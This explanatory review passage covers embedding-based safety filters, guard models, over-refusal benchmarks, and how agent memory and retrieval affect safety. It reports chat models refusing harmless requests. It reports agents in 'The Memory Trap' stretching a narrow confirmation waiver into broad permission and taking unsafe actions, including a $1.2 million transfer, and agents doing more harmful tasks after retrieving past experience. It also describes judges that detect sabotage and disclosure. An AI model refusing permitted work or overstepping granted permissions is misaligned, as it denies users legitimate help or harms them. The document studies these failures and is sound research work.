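The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula does not measure harm, so what a filter that uses it flags depends on what the encoder represents and which examples the designer chooses for comparison.

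### Closeness to the average safe response

The filter that Kadadekar tested needs no examples of harm because it scores each response only by how close it is to the average safe response. A recent detector for sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when triggered, uses the same rule.

Two of the four encoders in the test, MiniLM and mpnet, were built to compare sentences. The other two used a small and a larger version of Qwen2.5, a general language model, and averaged its internal activations over the whole response.

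The test had to hold the topic fixed because unsafe responses tend to follow dangerous questions, so a filter can score well just by recognising the question. On the full BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF collections of labelled responses, a score computed from the prompts alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.73 and 0.83 respectively. Kadadekar therefore kept only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one of two responses to the same prompt was safe. The prompt-only score then fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Results on a third collection, Aegis 2.0, are weaker evidence because its prompts were not matched and a jury of language models supplied its labels.

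The table gives each method's AUROC for ranking safe responses above unsafe ones. Ranges cover the four encoders.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average safe response | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Length of the response | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.59–0.62 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.75–0.79 |
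| Classifier trained on both labels | 0.63–0.70 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.82–0.86 |

On the first two collections, closeness to the safe average was little better than guessing at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. On Aegis, unsafe responses were usually closer to the safe average than safe ones were. With every encoder and collection, closeness did worse than a classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and lists.

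An example in two dimensions shows how the inversion can happen. Suppose half of the safe responses point 40 degrees to the left of straight ahead and half point 40 degrees to the right, so their average points straight ahead. The unsafe responses all point 10 degrees to the right. Each safe response has a cosine of 0.77 with the safe average and each unsafe one has a cosine of 0.98, so the filter rates every unsafe response as safer than every safe one. If the unsafe responses pointed 90 degrees to the right instead, their cosine would be 0 and the filter would work perfectly. The safe responses are the same in both cases, so a designer can't tell from safe examples alone which case applies. Kadadekar proves this in general.

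The remedy is to add a reference set of unsafe responses. If μₛ and μᵤ are the averages of the safe and unsafe embeddings, the score for a response z becomes

score(z) = z · (μₛ − μᵤ)

With these averages, safe responses score at least as high as unsafe ones on average, though the two groups can still overlap. In the example, the safe responses average −0.17, but those on the right score −0.28, which is lower than the unsafe responses' score of −0.25.

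On the real data, the reference set made more difference than the encoder. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding the reference set raised the AUROC by 0.18 to 0.26, depending on the encoder. With it, the best and worst encoders differed by only 0.07. Comparing encoders while keeping the one-sided score would have missed most of the available improvement.

Neither score makes a usable filter. When Kadadekar set the threshold to let through about 5 per cent of unsafe responses, the MiniLM version of the one-sided score accepted only 6.1 per cent of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.9 per cent in Aegis. With the reference, these shares rose to 17.0 and 24.5 per cent, so the filter still rejected at least three-quarters of the safe responses. On BeaverTails, the reference made almost no difference (8.2 against 8.4 per cent).

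A designer can use the average of an unlabelled sample as the reference to subtract, provided the sample contains enough unsafe responses. When only 5 per cent were unsafe, the scores were close to chance. Using between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses to other prompts recovered most of the improvement. A designer who hoped to use ordinary chat logs as the reference would therefore probably do better to label a few hundred unsafe responses.

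These results concern one average and one cosine. They don't rule out density models or Mahalanobis distance.

### Training a classifier on the embeddings

A filter can also learn from labelled examples which directions in the embedding matter. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers using BGE-small, a compact English encoder. A classifier converts the list into a probability of harm, and the filter blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25. Speed is the main reason for this design. Embedding a prompt took about 35 milliseconds, whereas Llama Guard 2, which uses a full language model to classify prompts, took 255.

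The classifiers trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts. The best of seven caught 95.9 per cent of the harmful test prompts, and 95.2 per cent of the prompts it blocked were harmful. A rule based on the five nearest training prompts caught only 86.0 per cent, so it missed more than three times as many harmful prompts. Both filters worked from the same embeddings, so the whole difference came from how each filter used them.

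The classifier's high accuracy may come partly from learning to tell the prompt collections apart, since all the benign prompts came from one collection and the harmful ones from others. Scores fell a lot when Kadadekar used matched prompts, which removed this kind of advantage.

Detection also dropped when harmful requests were worded to resemble benign ones. Ahmed and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to 0.03 for such requests, which restored detection in their test. They report that this caused no false alarms, because none of 2,000 benign prompts scored above 0.027. But if 4.8 per cent of the prompts blocked at a threshold of 0.25 were benign, some benign prompts must have scored above 0.25. The two figures can't both be right for the same prompts, so it is unclear how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause.

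Some evidence suggests that a safety filter works better with an encoder suited to the system it protects. *InGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-generation prompts that uses the embedding from the image generator's own text encoder. With all five generators tested, the filter classified risks more accurately and raised fewer false alarms than two classifiers built on separate language models. The comparison changed both the classifier and the encoder, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the embedding.

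### Harmless requests that look harmful

A safety filter that relies too much on violent words will wrongly flag harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest, a standard set of prompts for measuring this error, contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmful counterparts. Arbiter, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless requests.

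Other guards did much worse on similar tests. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 18 per cent on harmless questions about images that contained safety-related words, and rates of 45 to 82 per cent for the methods it was compared with. False alarms can also increase with the number of suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard called Granite flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6 per cent of those with three, while a guard called LLaDA-Guard flagged no prompts in either group.

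Matching prompts against stored examples can cause a safety filter to flag benign prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its guard flagged 1.6 per cent of benign prompts, and attributes these errors mainly to cautious matching with retrieved examples.

A guard's low false-alarm rate on one kind of look-alike is weak evidence of a low rate on another. ShieldGemma, a family of guard models, raised no false alarms in the test with suspicious words. But *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers, found that ShieldGemma models made far more false alarms than misses throughout.

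Even without a separate filter, chat models also refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured this in 21 open models. The table gives results for four of them on OR-Bench, a large set of prompts that test over-refusal.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
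| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The models must differ in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, not only in how cautious they are. If they differed only in where they set a threshold on the same scale of danger, those that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer unsafe answers. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, practically zero. Qwen made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama, and Airavata made many of both.

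A stricter test keeps the request the same and changes only the dangerous part. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with different target proteins. One target is a harmless human protein, one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and one is subject to the tightest controls. An embedding of the whole prompt could easily place all three versions close together because they are almost the same.

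Refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across 19 models. Grok 4.20 was best at separating harmless from high-risk versions, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at separating them than earlier versions of Opus, and no better at detecting the high-risk ones.

Refusals are rarer on ordinary traffic than in look-alike tests, which concentrate on the hardest cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3 to 4.3 per cent for three open models on 100,000 real chat prompts, some of which may have been rightly refused. Rates from look-alike tests therefore don't predict how often a typical user will be refused. These tests matter more to people whose work involves alarming words, such as nurses and security engineers.

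Several studies have looked for the cause of over-refusal in the models' internal representations. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models were most likely to refuse harmless prompts that lay near the region of harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that the representations of wrongly refused prompts overlapped with those of malicious prompts.

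*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests how training could produce this overlap. It took harmful training prompts, removed the words that expressed the harm, and treated the remaining text as possible refusal triggers. Harmless prompts that the models refused were closer to these triggers than those they answered. Training may therefore teach a model to associate refusal with harmless phrases that appeared in harmful requests. Distances alone can't prove this, because something else in the prompt could cause both the closeness and the refusal.

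### When an agent carries a permission too far

Agents that remember earlier sessions can make a similar mistake with permissions. Such an agent writes records, a rule selects some of them for a new task, and the model acts on those. An embedding usually affects only the selection, so harm that occurs without a selection step must have another cause.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by giving agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six phrases like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. They ran each model on all 120 combinations of chore and phrase.

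The researchers then placed the notes in new sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of these, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, an optional check would have revealed a problem. A model judge rated the stakes of the original chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at a median of 9. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking the user or running the check.

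The table shows the average share of unsafe actions in the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user. Some sessions included the full transcript of the original chore instead of the agent's note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
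| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an outside account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs. When its memory included a note from a session in which it had deleted some benchmark results, it applied the configuration in all ten.

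Part of the problem was how the agents wrote the notes. In the payment example, the user had waived confirmation for one deletion, but the note said that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A judge rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But transcripts, which recorded the user's exact words, also increased unsafe actions. Even notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. More careful wording would therefore not be enough on its own.

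The system loaded every note automatically, so no embedding contributed to these errors. The models also applied the notes to dissimilar tasks. All the permissions came from coding, yet unsafe actions were about as common in everyday matters such as care visits. The two rates differed by less than 9 percentage points for every model in the table.

A retrieval step might have helped by leaving the note out when the new task looked different. Retrieval would be less reliable for a risky deletion, because it closely resembles the original chore. A note that no longer mentions the chore could also match almost any request for action. The tasks were designed to provoke the error, and most of the models came from one company, so the rates don't show how often the error happens in ordinary use.

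### What similarity-based retrieval adds

Most agents with large memories can't load everything, so they retrieve the records most similar to the current task. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of agent memory, describes this as the dominant approach and notes that it assumes similar meaning implies relevance. According to the survey, comparing embeddings also often misses the structure of a procedure. Two procedures can read almost alike even if only one includes a backup before the deletion.

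*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is useful when the old solution still applies, but risky when the new task differs in one important detail, because the high similarity makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did before.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how retrieved experience affects agents' safety. The agents stored experience from harmless tasks only and retrieved three items at each step. The researchers then gave them harmful web tasks and counted how many the agents carried out. As a control, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length.

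| Model | No experience | Retrieved experience | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the experience caused the increase, since longer prompts alone made almost no difference. The stored items described how to get things done, and an item that was harmless in its original task could encourage the agent to carry out a harmful task. Retrieving more items made the results worse. Adding past refusals to the memory reduced harmful actions, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

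This control doesn't show whether the relevance of the retrieved items mattered. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with randomly chosen items. If random items had the same effect, a better embedding would not solve the problem.

Some designs no longer rely on similarity alone. *Hippo* (2026) uses embeddings to find candidate experiences, then has the agent decide which apply to the task. The agent could catch a difference that the embedding misses, but it can't choose an experience that the embedding search left out. The agents in *The Memory Trap* could also judge whether a note applied, and they often judged badly.

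In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the system embeds the task instruction and the beginning of the agent's first observation. It retrieves five past attempts by default. A separate component uses similar past tasks to decide how to use the memory, and ignores them if their average similarity is below a set minimum. This minimum is a sensible precaution, but the embedding covers only the start of the task. In many of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, the reason for caution appeared only after the agent had inspected something, so an embedding computed earlier can't include it.

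### Retrieving the three nearest cases

These choices arise in the judges used by Luo, Mao and colleagues' *Workerville* (2026), a benchmark that tests how pressure from simulated managers, colleagues and memories affects an agent's behaviour. Three language-model judges read the record of each run. One looks for unauthorised disclosure, one for destructive operations and one for work that the agent deliberately did badly. Each has its own memory of 238 to 477 human-labelled cases.

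To judge a new run, the system does the following:

1. It writes a short record of the task, the agent's actions and the relevant evidence.
2. It embeds the record with an encoder called Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5 and keeps the first 512 numbers.
3. It finds the three labelled cases with the highest cosine similarity.
4. It gives the judge these cases, with their labels and the reasons for them, alongside the new record and a definition of the offence.

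The first two steps determine the representation, and the third sets the measure and the number of neighbours. The system always supplies three cases, even if none is much like the new run. The written definition provides some protection against poor matches, because the judge doesn't have to copy the nearest label.

Similarity also determined which cases people labelled. The researchers embedded the available runs in the same way and grouped them with FINCH, a hierarchical clustering method. They chose the level of the hierarchy with the number of groups closest to a tenth of the number of runs, and sent the most central run in each group to human experts. If a rare kind of failure shared a group with more common behaviour, the experts would probably not have seen it, and the judges would have no example of it.

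Luo and colleagues compared three language models as judges on 200 runs for each offence, half of them safe. The judges agreed with human experts 98.0, 97.5 and 95.0 per cent of the time, so the choice of model changed agreement by up to 3 percentage points. The encoder, number of dimensions, cosine measure and clustering method all came from an earlier system, AgentAuditor, and were the same for every judge, so the comparison can't show how much the embedding contributes.

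The high agreement may also depend on the memory containing the same tasks that are being judged. The benchmark repeats 210 tasks under 16 sets of conditions with six agents, so a judge could still retrieve the same task from another run even though the researchers kept the test runs out of the memory. A new task would have no such close match, and the judge would have to rely more on the definition and on cases that are only partly similar.
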